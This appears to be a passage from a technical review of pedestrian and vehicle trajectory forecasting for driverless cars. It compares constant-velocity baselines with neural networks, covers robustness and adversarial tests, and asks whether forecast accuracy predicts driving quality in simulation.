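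Weng and colleagues recalculated the scores of leading pedestrian forecasters this way on ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, with 20 guesses each. The joint errors were often twice the separate ones. When they trained one network to reduce joint error as well, its joint error on ETH/UCY was 7% lower than the previous best, and its collision rate (the share of people whose forecast paths came within 20 cm of somebody else's) fell by 16%.

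Part of the doubling comes from the measure itself. A joint error can never be lower than the separate error for the same forecasts, and the gap grows with the number of people. Ten pedestrians who each choose independently between two paths can produce 1,024 different scenes, and 20 guesses cover only about 2% of them, so even a perfect forecaster would score worse on the joint measure. Waymo's interactive test avoids most of this problem by requiring forecasts for only two road users at a time. On that test, Ettinger and colleagues found that training a simple network on pairs instead of single vehicles reduced its average error 8 s ahead from 4.16 m to 3.81 m.

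Another check is how often forecast paths collide with other road users. In Waymo's standard validation scenes, constant-velocity forecasts overlapped with another road user's recorded position for 38% of vehicles, and a basic neural network's forecasts did so for 28%. Real vehicles almost never touch, so anyone could spot these errors without knowing what the driver did next.

### Constant velocity against neural networks

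Schöller and colleagues' main finding was that plain constant velocity beat all the neural networks they tested on ETH/UCY when every method gave a single path. Its average error was 0.39 m, against 0.44 m for the best network. With 20 guesses, constant velocity with random angles had an error of 0.28 m, and the best network had 0.32 m.

One reason they found was that networks memorised the layout of the training scenes. In four of the five scenes people mostly walk from side to side in the picture, but in the fifth, outside a hotel, they mostly walk up and down. A simple network trained on the other four had an error of 1.59 m on the hotel scene. After the team trained it on relative movements and rotated the training paths at random, the error fell to 0.30 m.

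Networks given only a pedestrian's latest step did as well as networks given eight positions. Networks given the true future positions of the 12 nearest people did no better than networks given no information about neighbours. Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions between pedestrians are either too complex to predict or too weak to matter on average. They added that vehicles might be different because their environment is much more structured.

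Later results support that suggestion. Ettinger and colleagues added information to a basic network step by step, always allowing it six guesses. Letting it model how road users affect one another cut the average error from 2.63 m to 1.67 m for vehicles and from 1.86 m to 1.50 m for cyclists, but made almost no difference for pedestrians (0.73 m before and 0.74 m after). Adding a map reduced the error for all three groups, though least for pedestrians.

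For vehicles, assuming constant velocity is no longer competitive with neural networks. In Argoverse 2, the constant-velocity path ended 17.4 m from the true position on average, compared with 7.7 m for WIMP, a neural network from 2020. This comparison overstates the networks' advantage a little, since Argoverse 2, like Waymo Open Motion, deliberately favours road users who turn, brake or change lanes. On an empty motorway the gap would be much smaller. But a driverless car most needs a forecast when other road users are turning, braking or changing lanes.

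The case for networks has also become stronger for pedestrians, though the evidence is less clear-cut. In their review of work from 2020 to 2024, Finet and colleagues describe the move from physics-based to learned models as nearly complete and say the learned models are more accurate. But many of the gains since 2019 were measured with best-of-20 scores, which reward spreading out the guesses, so beating constant velocity on that score alone doesn't show that a learned model predicts better where people are going. A fair test would give constant velocity the same number of guesses, as Schöller and colleagues did.

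### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

The table compares single networks and leaves out entries that merge several models. The 2022 figures come from Wilson and colleagues' copy of the Argoverse 2 leaderboard. The newer figures come from the results published with MoCAR and with Zhou and colleagues' joint model.

| Test | December 2022 | Newest results |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2: closest of six end points, 6 s ahead | 1.34 m (GANet) | 1.16 m (DONUT, 2025); 1.17 m (MoCAR, 2026) |
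| Argoverse 2: end point of the most confident path | 4.48 m (GANet) | 3.74 m (DeMo, 2024); just over 4 m (DONUT and MoCAR) |
| Waymo interaction: closest of six joint futures, average of the end-point errors 3 s, 5 s and 8 s ahead | – | 1.69 m (Zhou and colleagues, 2025 contest) |

The closest-of-six error fell by 18 cm, or 13%, in about three years. The error of the most confident path fell by 17%, but the best result is from 2024, and the 2025 and 2026 networks are worse. The most confident path is still more than three times as far off as the closest of six. Current networks usually include a path close to the real one among their guesses, but they are much worse at identifying which guess that is.

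Progress on Waymo's mAP is harder to measure. Ettinger and colleagues' 2021 baseline scored between 0.20 and 0.24 on the test set, depending on the type of road user, and Zhou and colleagues reached 0.42 on the validation set with separate forecasts. The baseline figures cover only forecasts 8 s ahead, and an average that included shorter horizons would be higher, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

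The margins between the leading methods have become very small. DONUT and MoCAR differ by 1 cm on a test of 25,000 scenes, a gap that could come from chance in training. Similarly, on the first Argoverse dataset, the best minFDE barely improved after early 2020 although new methods kept appearing. Wilson and colleagues responded by extending the horizon from 3 s to 6 s and choosing harder scenes.

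## Stress tests: altered scenes, new cities and imperfect sensing

The test scenes in a benchmark usually come from the same cities and fleet of cars as the training scenes, so a network can score well by learning patterns that hold only in that data. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, describe two ways to look for this weakness. Researchers can score a forecaster on a chosen slice of real recordings, such as near-collisions or a single city, or they can alter the recordings and measure how much the forecasts change. Altering recordings is easy and avoids relying on the most interesting real slices, which are small, but it can produce scenes that would never happen.

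### Hiding the neighbours

If a network has learned how people react to one another, its forecasts should get worse when researchers hide everyone except the person it is forecasting. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried this on leading networks of the time in *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021). On ETH/UCY and nuScenes, hiding the neighbours changed the average error by 1 cm at most. The real neighbours contributed almost nothing to the forecast, about as much as a random person the team added from another moment or scene.

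The same kind of network did learn from neighbours when the team trained it on recordings of professional basketball, where all the players react to one another. Hiding the other players and the ball raised the error of Trajectron++, a 2020 network, by 36%. So the networks could learn interactions, but the usual datasets contained too few of them, or too weak ones, for the networks to learn from. Schöller and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about pedestrians.

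Newer networks trained on Waymo's data do depend on neighbours. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) hid all the neighbours from MTR, the 2022 network, and its average error rose from 0.70 m to 0.89 m. The error of QEANet, a 2024 network trained on nuScenes, rose less, from 1.20 m to 1.32 m. Part of each rise may have occurred because the emptied scenes look unlike anything in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues avoided that problem by training separate networks with and without interactions, and they too found a large benefit for vehicles.

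### Removing road users who had no influence

Using neighbours helps only if the network uses the right ones. To test this, researchers at Google and Waymo asked people to watch scenes from Waymo's validation data and mark every road user who influenced the recording car (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *Causal Agents*). Five people judged each scene, and a road user counted as an influence if any one of them said so. Even with this generous rule, only 13% of road users counted. The team then deleted the other 87% and had the networks forecast the recording car's path again. The car's true path should be the same without them, so an ideal forecast would not change.

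The average error hardly changed either, rising by 2% to 8% for the six networks they tested. But large changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, as when one scene's error rises by half a metre and another's falls by half a metre. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction, and found that it was 25% to 38% of the original error. The error changed little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in some and by as much as 8 m in a few. In one scene, the network no longer forecast the right turn that the car went on to make.

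Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes for these shifts. A network may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. It may use parked cars to infer where the road is, even though it has a map. It may also have seen few nearly empty scenes in training, which would explain why deleting more road users caused bigger shifts. Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced the shifts and the ordinary error, and so did adding more training data.

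The test covers only forecasts of the recording car, whereas a driverless car needs forecasts of everyone else. The altered scenes can also be inconsistent, because the labellers marked only influences on the recording car. A cyclist who swerved round a parked van, for example, still swerves after the van has been removed. Road users that don't influence the driver can also provide useful information. A line of parked cars doesn't affect a driver who is going straight on, but it shows where the kerb is. So a forecast that shifts slightly when those cars are removed isn't necessarily faulty, though one that no longer includes a right turn is.

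Jost and colleagues repeated the deletion test in 2026. The error shifted by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, a 2023 network, about half the shift found in 2022. They trained the networks on only a fifth of Waymo's data, which should have made the shifts larger if anything, so the newer designs are probably more robust. When they deleted the road users who did matter, the error rightly shifted much more, by 62% and 73%.

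Jost and colleagues also measured how the score changed when each neighbour joined the scene, averaged over many random orders of adding the neighbours. Some neighbours improved QEANet's forecasts, but a larger number made them worse. With only the helpful ones, its average error was 1.11 m instead of 1.20 m. Part of that gain comes from the selection itself, because they chose the helpful neighbours after checking which ones had reduced the error. For MTR, dropping the harmful neighbours made almost no difference (0.695 m instead of 0.700 m), so the problem is not equally serious for every model.

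The comparison between copies of the same network is more worrying. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting values. The five copies had nearly the same error, but they agreed on which neighbours were helpful only about as often as expected by chance. Retraining a forecaster could therefore change how it responds to a particular scene without changing its benchmark score.

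Several methods try to make networks ignore irrelevant road users. CaDeT, which Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, separates the features that seem to matter from the rest, replaces the rest with random substitutes, and trains the network to keep its forecast steady. Jost and colleagues added a module that compresses information about neighbours. The module reduced the shift from 12.7% to 11.6% for MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% for EDA, but the networks got no better at identifying which neighbours mattered.

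In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) made the deletion test harder. They trained and validated four networks from 2021 and 2022 on 85% of about 45,000 Waymo scenes. They held back the 15% with the largest number of irrelevant road users, deleted those road users, and tested the networks on the altered scenes. The closest of six forecasts ended 21% to 27% further from the true end point than on scenes like the training data. But the error of a simple network that received only the forecast vehicle's past track also rose by 12%. Deleting neighbours can't affect that network, so about half of the 21% to 27% increase arose because the crowded scenes were harder to begin with.

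### Small changes designed to mislead

An adversarial test makes small changes to a road user's past path, chosen to make the forecast as wrong as possible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the first such test on vehicles in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Their software moved recorded positions by up to 1 m, kept speeds and accelerations within the range found in the dataset, and adjusted the changes step by step to increase the error. Across ten pairings of network and dataset, the average error rose by 167%. On Apolloscape, a set of urban recordings from China, changes of at most 20 cm still raised it by 86%.

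In one scene, a car was driving straight alongside the driverless car. After changes of up to 50 cm spread over three seconds, the network forecast that the other car would drift an average of 1.27 m to the left, compared with 0.18 m before. A planner treated this as a lane change across the driverless car's path and called for braking at 12 m/s², far harder than the 7 m/s² emergency stop worked out earlier. A driver following behind would have little chance to react.

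Few people would drive a computed path to fool another car, so these results are mainly useful for showing the worst case. Ordinary errors do far less damage. When Jost and colleagues added random noise to the recorded positions, the forecast error changed by only about 1% to 2%. Random errors mostly cancel out, whereas an adversarial search finds the combination in which they add up.

The worst-case error depends on whether the altered path must be one a real vehicle could drive. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, using Trajectron++ and 1,024 left turns recorded in a driving simulator. Moving the positions freely, by up to 90 cm, raised the average error from 0.12 m to 4.05 m. But the altered paths needed an average acceleration of 53 m/s², more than five times that of gravity,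 and turns with a radius of about 5 cm. Zhang and colleagues' method also produced impossible accelerations on the same recordings.

The time between recorded positions explains much of this. Acceleration is estimated from three successive positions:

*a* = (*x*₊ − 2*x* + *x*₋) / Δ*t*²

Here *x* is the middle position, *x*₋ and *x*₊ are the ones before and after it, and Δ*t* is the time between them. Moving the middle position by 20 cm changes the numerator by 40 cm. With half a second between positions, as in Apolloscape, the acceleration changes by 1.6 m/s², which any driver can manage. With a tenth of a second, as in the simulator recordings, it changes by 40 m/s². A limit in centimetres therefore does very little to ensure that the motion is realistic.

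Schumann and colleagues instead altered the acceleration and steering, and required that the driver could still complete the same turn afterwards. Changes aimed at the average error raised it from 0.12 m to 0.25 m, and changes aimed at the end point raised it to 0.58 m. Both increases are still large, especially for forecasts that reached only 1.2 s ahead. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which also kept the altered paths drivable, had earlier raised the errors of leading networks by more than 50%.

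The objection that altered scenes are unrealistic therefore rules out most of the most alarming figures, but a real weakness remains. The objection is strongest when cars' positions are changed freely, since a forecaster may do badly only because a car moves in a way no real car can. It is weaker for deletions, because a street with fewer parked cars is still an ordinary street.

Training on altered examples improved results on altered data by 46% in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), and made results on ordinary data only 3% worse. More varied training data also seems to help. Of the four networks compared in *STEP* (2025), three held up better under adversarial changes after training on Argoverse 2 than after training on a smaller set of recordings from roundabouts. The fourth, ADAPT, was hardly affected by changes designed to mislead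 other networks.

A newer approach is to prove a limit on how far an altered input can shift a forecast. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, adapted a technique called randomised smoothing to pedestrian forecasts. The forecaster runs many times on copies of the input with random noise added, and a program combines the results. The combined forecast changes only gradually as the input changes, so researchers can calculate a radius within which no alteration will push it past a stated bound. The guarantee covers small shifts in position, but not a pedestrian who does something that the training data never included.

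### New roads and new cities

A forecaster trained in one place may have learned that place's roads instead of how people drive. Schöller and colleagues found a small-scale version of this problem when networks trained on four ETH/UCY scenes failed on the hotel scene. Similarly, the performance of crossing forecasters trained on PIE fell to roughly chance on JAAD.

Navarro and colleagues used Waymo's data to test forecasts on unfamiliar roads, holding back groups of scenes whose layouts differed most from the rest. These were mainly long, straight corridors with few junctions, which ought to be easy. The simple network, which had no map, did slightly better on them, with an end-point error about 5% lower. The four full networks all did worse, by about 8% for Wayformer and MTR, the two largest, 17% for SceneTransformer and 37% for AutoBot, the smallest. They had apparently learned to use the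 map in ways that suited complicated junctions but worked poorly on plain roads. The team trained each network only once per test, so the order of the four could be partly luck, but all four did worse.

This was still a mild test, since the straight roads were in the same six American cities and were recorded by the same sensors. A new country changes more, including road markings, driving customs and sometimes the side of the road. A network trained only on Waymo Open Motion or Argoverse 2 has had no examples of traffic that keeps to the left. Hagenus and colleagues note that public data come mostly from the United States, Western Europe and East Asia, and suggest training separate models for each region. That would work for a robotaxi service confined to a few cities, but it would be much harder for a car sold worldwide.

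The clearest example of a forecaster doing badly in a new city is MUSE-VAE, which predicts pedestrians' paths using a simple map of where people can walk. On nuScenes, where training and test scenes often share streets, it was the most accurate of the three networks with published scores, averaging an error of 1.38 m for the closest of five forecasts. When researchers tested it in Tartu, Estonia, it was the worst of four, at 1.91 m. Its map had only a few categories, so even very simple map knowledge transferred poorly.

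### Forecasting from real sensor output

The Tartu study's main purpose was to test forecasters on what a car's own software detects, which is messier than benchmark tracks. For *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, from the universities of Tartu and Hertfordshire, replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of raw recordings through the detection and tracking software of Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system that runs on a Lexus in Tartu. They gave the resulting tracks to the forecasters, which had to finish within 0.4 s on a laptop that was also running the rest of the driving system.

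The team used networks already trained on ETH/UCY or the Stanford Drone Dataset, because the tracks from the car had too many errors to train on. Each network received up to 3.2 s of past motion and forecast the next 4.8 s. The table gives the average error in metres for the closest forecast.

| Forecaster | 1 forecast | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – |
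| PECNet (2020) | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet (2022) | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj (2023) | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE (2022) | 2.59 | 1.91 | too slow |

With one forecast each, constant velocity beat every network. The networks did better only when they were allowed several guesses, and constant velocity was never tested that way. The errors were also several times larger than on clean data. For ETH/UCY, Zabolotnii and colleagues list an average error of 0.52 m for constant velocity, and errors between 0.17 m and 0.29 m for the three networks scored there with 20 guesses.

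Not all of that increase comes from poor forecasting. The recorded future that serves as the right answer also came from the tracker, so its mistakes count as forecast errors. Errors in tracked speed also cause larger forecast errors at longer horizons. If the tracker gives a pedestrian who is standing still a speed of 0.3 m/s, the constant-velocity forecast will be 1.4 m out after 4.8 s. Delays between modules also made results vary between repeated runs on one recording, typically by 3% to 6%. This variation is not much smaller than the 9% gap between constant velocity and PECNet, the best network with one forecast. Tartu is also a quiet city where many pedestrians stand still, which suits constant velocity.

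Late detection makes forecasting harder still. Some pedestrians came into view only when they were already close to the car, too late to build up 3.2 s of history. When the team gave the networks only the last two positions instead of eight, PECNet's error with five guesses rose from 1.64 m to 2.04 m and SGNet's from 1.39 m to 2.19 m. GATraj's error rose much less, from 1.13 m to 1.28 m. A car may do better with a forecaster that works well on short tracks than with one that is slightly more accurate on long ones.

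Simpler tests of poor sensing can miss these problems. *Beyond Patterns* (2025) describes a test that removes 20% or 40% of frames at random, but a parked van hides a pedestrian for many frames in a row, often just before she steps out. Software can also lose a track it already has. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassified her.

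*Agent Behaviour Prediction for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Zabolotnii, June 2026) reports a further test in Tartu with different recordings and different detection and tracking software. The test included a hand-built forecaster that assumes each pedestrian will make the smallest change of velocity that avoids a collision. It rules out some velocities using a map of walkable ground and the direction of the pedestrian's gaze, which software estimates from head pose. With one forecast, the hand-built forecaster had an average error of 0.97 m, compared with 1.50 m for the best network. Adding one forecast from GATraj reduced the error to 0.87 m, lower than any network achieved with five forecasts, though GATraj alone reached 0.83 m with ten.

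These results suggest that gaze and a map can help more than a larger network. But the published figures don't separate the two and leave out constant velocity, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Zabolotnii has tried to get similar information from camera images with a learned model, with very little improvement so far. The Tartu results probably overstate the problem for a car like Waymo's, because the networks compared date from 2020 to 2023 and a commercial company would train its forecaster on its own sensors' output.

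The pedestrians in the recordings also did not react to the forecasts. Zabolotnii tried to make the replay reactive, but the results then varied too much between runs to be reproducible.

### Scoring rare cases separately

Averages can hide failures in rare scenes, so researchers also report scores for particular manoeuvres, such as MoCAR's error on turns of at least 45 degrees. Zhang and colleagues found that, in unaltered scenes, errors were 31% higher when vehicles sped up or slowed down by more than 1 m/s² on average. These were typically turns and stops at junctions, where accurate forecasts of what a driver will do matter most to a planner.

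To find dangerous scenes automatically, researchers use measures such as time to collision, hard acceleration and the braking a driver would need to avoid a crash. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. Navarro and colleagues combined measures of this kind into a single score and held back the 15% of Waymo scenes that were most safety-relevant to the forecast vehicle. On those scenes, the four networks' end-point error rose by 8% to 21%. Their collision rate, the share of scenes in which a forecast path came within 25 cm of another road user's recorded path, rose by 21% to 45%. The miss rate hardly changed. For Wayformer, it rose by 1% while the collision rate rose by 27%, so tracking the miss rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

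Collision rate is not a reliable measure by itself, though, because a forecast path can avoid other road users by being in the wrong place. On ordinary scenes, the simple network without a map had an end-point error of 10.7 m, more than four times Wayformer's, but a lower collision rate (4.6% against 6.1%).

Safety scores like these don't pick out rule-breaking, because a driver who runs a red light on an empty street creates no conflict and gets a low score. Researchers could find such cases in Waymo's data, which records the state of traffic lights, but there might be too few for a reliable average. If one scene in 1,000 contained a serious violation, Navarro and colleagues' 45,000 scenes would include about 45, and their 15% test portion about seven. Hagenus and colleagues call this shortage the "curse of rarity". Collecting more data would help, but it is expensive because nearly all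 of the extra driving is routine.

### Measures of surprise

Choosing rare cases by hand finds only the kinds of event that somebody thought of. A measure of surprise can find others, because it picks out moments when a road user did something that the forecaster had considered unlikely. The simplest version is called surprisal. If the forecaster gave an outcome the probability *p*, then:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

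This score is measured in bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it is the likelihood score that researchers use to test path forecasts and that Makansi and colleagues used to measure what neighbours contribute.

A forecaster might give a pedestrian a 1% chance of crossing and predict the crossing path accurately. If she then crosses, the closest-of-six error is close to zero, but the surprisal is 6.6 bits. A single high surprisal doesn't prove the forecaster was wrong, because an outcome with a true probability of 1% happens about once in 100 times.

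A second measure, Bayesian surprise, compares the forecast before and after a new observation:

Bayesian surprise = Σ *p*(new) × log₂ (*p*(new) / *p*(old))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. If a pedestrian turns her head and the forecast chance that she will cross jumps from 10% to 60%, the score is 0.6 × log₂ 6 + 0.4 × log₂ (0.4/0.9), or about 1.1 bits. Surprisal can be calculated only once the outcome is known, but this measure is available as soon as the forecast changes, so a car could use it while driving, for example to slow down when a scene stops developing as expected.

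Both measures depend on the forecaster's own probabilities. A forecaster that always gives every outcome the same chance would never produce a high score, whatever people did, and one that ignores a turned head would show no Bayesian surprise when it should. Surprisal for positions on a map is also harder to interpret because it uses probability density, which depends on the unit of length and can exceed 1. The scores can therefore be negative, as some of Makansi and colleagues' are. They are useful for comparing forecasters on the same data, but a score of zero has no special meaning.

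## Simulation: does a more accurate forecast make for better driving?

A forecast affects safety only by changing how the car drives. One forecaster can be half a metre more accurate than another and still lead to worse driving if the errors it avoids would never have changed the car's plan. To find out whether better accuracy improves driving, researchers have to connect a forecaster to a planner, let the planner drive, and score the driving.

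### Why recorded traffic can't answer

Suppose a recording shows a driver passing a crossing at a steady 50 km/h while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. Researchers replay the scene with a driverless car in the driver's place. Its forecaster gives the pedestrian a 40% chance of stepping out, so the planner slows the car. A real pedestrian might then cross, as people often do when a car slows, but the recorded one stays on the kerb because she was responding to a driver who kept going. The test therefore scores the forecast as poor and the braking as unnecessary, and neither result is reliable.

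The recorded driver behind doesn't respond either, and may run into the tested car if it slows down. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separately the collisions that the tested car caused. Replay can also make driving too easy. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) points out that a gap is certain to appear where the recorded driver merged, so a car can learn to wait for it instead of negotiating for space.

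Open-loop tests also don't show how a model's own small errors build up, because every forecast starts from recorded positions. Yadav and Meisen measured this effect by training a network to forecast the path a human driver would take, then having a simulated car follow that path for six seconds among replayed traffic. At a busy junction in Frankfurt, the car collided in 1.4% of runs when it planned once and in 14.0% when it replanned every half second. Replanning led to more collisions, despite using newer information, because each new plan started from a position slightly unlike anything in the training data.

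A second version, trained partly on its own drifted positions, had a collision rate of 5.8% at the half-second setting. On nuScenes, it collided up to 27% less often than the first version. But the two stayed equally close to the human driver's path, so displacement error alone would not have shown the difference.

### Eight forecasters and two planners

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested directly whether more accurate forecasts lead to better driving. They compared eight forecasters, ranging from a constant-velocity model to HiVT and LaneGCN, two neural networks that use the map and the surrounding traffic. Each forecaster supplied forecasts to a car in SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real street maps with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that respond to one another and to the car. In each experiment, the car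 had to follow 50 m routes in 50 random scenarios per forecaster.

One of two planners controlled the car's speed. RVO, a simple planner, plans over a short time window and treats each forecast as certain. DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for the way other road users may respond to the car's actions. The driving score was the average of three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: how rarely the car came within 1 m of anyone, its average speed, and how smoothly it drove. The first measure used near approaches because DESPOT hardly ever caused a collision.

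Tran and colleagues trained the forecasters on scenes recorded in the same simulator, so unfamiliar streets can't explain the results. On those recordings, a forecaster's average error had no reliable link to how well the car drove. When DESPOT was used, the car tended to drive better with forecasters that had larger errors, which Tran and colleagues dismiss as implausible. Scoring only the closest of six forecasts made the error a somewhat better guide to driving with RVO, but with DESPOT larger errors still went with better driving.

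They then measured each forecaster's error while it was helping to drive the car, and the link between error and driving quality became strong. Their explanation is that a forecaster changes the traffic it has to forecast. If its forecasts make the car hesitate in the middle of a junction, people swerve around the car. The forecaster then has to predict that swerving, which doesn't appear in a recording made with a different driver.

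To compare this effect with others, they checked how far each change to the error measure moved the correlation between error and driving in the right direction:

| Change to the error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure error in the reacting simulation | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Score the best of several forecasts | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Count only road users who may affect the car's plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
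| Include road users who were partly hidden | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Whole gap to close | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the missing reactions account for 77% of the gap with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. But the effects of the four changes overlap, and their shares add up to 142% of the gap with RVO and 197% with DESPOT. By the same arithmetic, scoring the best of several forecasts would account for 70% of the gap with RVO. The missing reactions are clearly the largest factor with DESPOT, but only narrowly the largest with RVO.

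These figures also allow a rough estimate of the "strong" correlation. If the whole gap is the distance to a perfect correlation of −1, the correlation between forecast error and driving performance in the reacting simulation was about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight forecasters, a correlation of −0.51 could easily be due to chance, and Tran and colleagues call the DESPOT result unsatisfactory.

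The error and the driving score also come from the same runs, so a third factor may affect both. When a car keeps its distance, for example, fewer people swerve around it, so they are easier to forecast and there are fewer near approaches. Anyone who has run the simulation to measure the error can score the driving directly instead. The result is most useful for explaining why errors measured on recordings are misleading.

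### Constant velocity beats slower networks

DESPOT needs new forecasts as it compares many possible plans before each move, so a slow forecaster leaves it with fewer plans to choose from. Tran and colleagues tested this by running the simulator at different speeds. At 30 Hz, simulated time passes as fast as real time. At 3 Hz and 1 Hz it passes more slowly, giving the planner 10 and 30 times as long to compute each move.

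| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Driving score, 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a simple recurrent network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies similar past paths) | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

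The car has time for about 30 constant-velocity forecasts in a thirtieth of a second, but only one from LaneGCN. This difference in speed explains most of the difference in their results. Constant velocity led LaneGCN by 0.116 at 30 decisions per second (30 Hz) and by only 0.019 at one per second (1 Hz). LaneGCN was still behind at 1 Hz, so its extra accuracy brought no visible benefit in this simulator.

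These results don't establish that driverless cars should use constant velocity, the simplest forecaster. The simulated pedestrians and drivers follow a built-in motion model, and if they move more steadily than real people, constant velocity will look better than it should. The simulator also gave the car perfect knowledge of where everyone was. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, and a company can design a planner that needs far fewer forecasts. The finding about computing time is more likely to apply to real cars. DONUT, one of the most accurate recent forecasters, would be far too slow for a planner that needs a new forecast for every plan it considers.

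### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

Some researchers have tried to keep the convenience of recordings and count only the errors that matter. One such measure, the planning KL divergence (PKL), was originally a test of object detection. The planner runs twice, once with the true positions of everyone in the scene and once with the system's estimates, and the measure compares the two sets of plans. If each run gives a probability to every candidate plan, the formula has the same form as Bayesian surprise:

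PKL = Σ *p*(true) × log₂ (*p*(true) / *p*(estimated))

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and with that knowledge the planner gives braking 90% and carrying on 10%. One forecast puts her 1 m too far along the crossing, still in the road, so the plan stays the same and the PKL is 0. Another puts her 1 m too far back, on the kerb, and the planner gives braking only 20%. The PKL is then 0.9 × log₂ 4.5 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.125, or about 1.65 bits. Displacement error is 1 m in both cases. (The numbers are invented.)

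Some related methods described by Tran and colleagues give more weight to road users the car reacts to more strongly, while others train the forecaster separately for each path the planner is considering. Tran and colleagues object that all of these methods still use recordings, so the other road users never respond to the changed plan. Their table suggests that the gain from choosing the right road users is real but small, at 0.17 to 0.20. The measures also inherit the planner's faults, so if a planner gives too little weight to cyclists, errors in forecasting them will hardly affect the score.

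Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, proposed in December 2025 that the score should depend on the scene. On an empty motorway they want an accurate forecast, while at a crowded junction they want one that covers many possible movements. A small network estimates the probability *P* that the scene is critical, and the score is:

score = *P* × spread − (1 − *P*) × average error

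The spread is the square root of the determinant of the covariance matrix of the forecast positions, and is proportional to the area of an ellipse drawn around them. At a junction with *P* = 0.9, a spread of 0.35 and an average error of 1.2 m, the score is 0.315 − 0.12 = 0.195. On a quiet road with *P* = 0.1, the same forecast scores −1.045.

Across 9,059 nuScenes scenes, with one planner and three forecasters, the score's correlation with driving performance was 0.22 for MTR, 0.27 for AutoBot and 0.18 for Wayformer. These correlations are weak, since even the highest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in driving performance. Displacement error was a worse guide, because lower errors went along with worse driving (correlations of −0.34 to −0.40).

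That last result probably doesn't mean that bad forecasts help. Da and colleagues compared each forecaster's results across scenes, whereas Tran and colleagues compared different forecasters with each other. On fast roads, errors in metres are larger and the car also scores more for speed, and these two effects alone could produce the pattern.

Another weakness of the formula is that it adds an area to a distance, so measuring in feet instead of metres would change the ranking. In critical scenes, a forecaster also scores better by scattering its guesses, even in places no one could plausibly go. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to the distance a road user could cover at the speed limit, which would help only with the wildest guesses. The spread alone correlated with driving performance at about −0.6 for two of the forecasters and +0.6 for the third, so it's hard to say what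 a large spread means.

### Grading the car's own plan

End-to-end systems output a path for the car, which researchers can grade directly. NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop test, checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, has the system drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles react. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues used published results collected in May 2026 to see whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones.

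For seven systems, they compared the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path with the closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the values they print give a weaker one of −0.14. The correlation should be negative if smaller errors go with better driving, but with seven systems it would have to be about −0.79 to be statistically significant. The data therefore don't establish a link, but there are too few systems to rule one out.

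Displacement error can be low simply because most drivers keep driving much as they were for the next few seconds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small network matched the best systems on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or anyone on it.

NAVSIM's own score did far better. Each component runs from 0 to 1:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

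NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. TTC depends on the time to collision, C on comfort and EP on progress along the route. A crash the car causes therefore makes the score 0. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of full progress scores 11/12, or 0.92, and one that makes no progress scores 7/12, or 0.58.

Across eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and closed-loop driving was 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for progress (EP) alone and only 0.45 for avoiding collisions (NC) alone, partly because all eight systems scored at least 97.8% on collisions and so differed little. Multiplying NC, EP and drivable area compliance (DAC), without the other two components, also gave 0.90.

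However, this score rates the car's own plan, not its forecasts of other people. A system can plan well with mediocre forecasts by keeping its distance, so we can't tell from the 0.90 how much improving the forecasts would help. The eight systems also differ in sensors, training data and size, so the best-built ones may simply do better on both tests.

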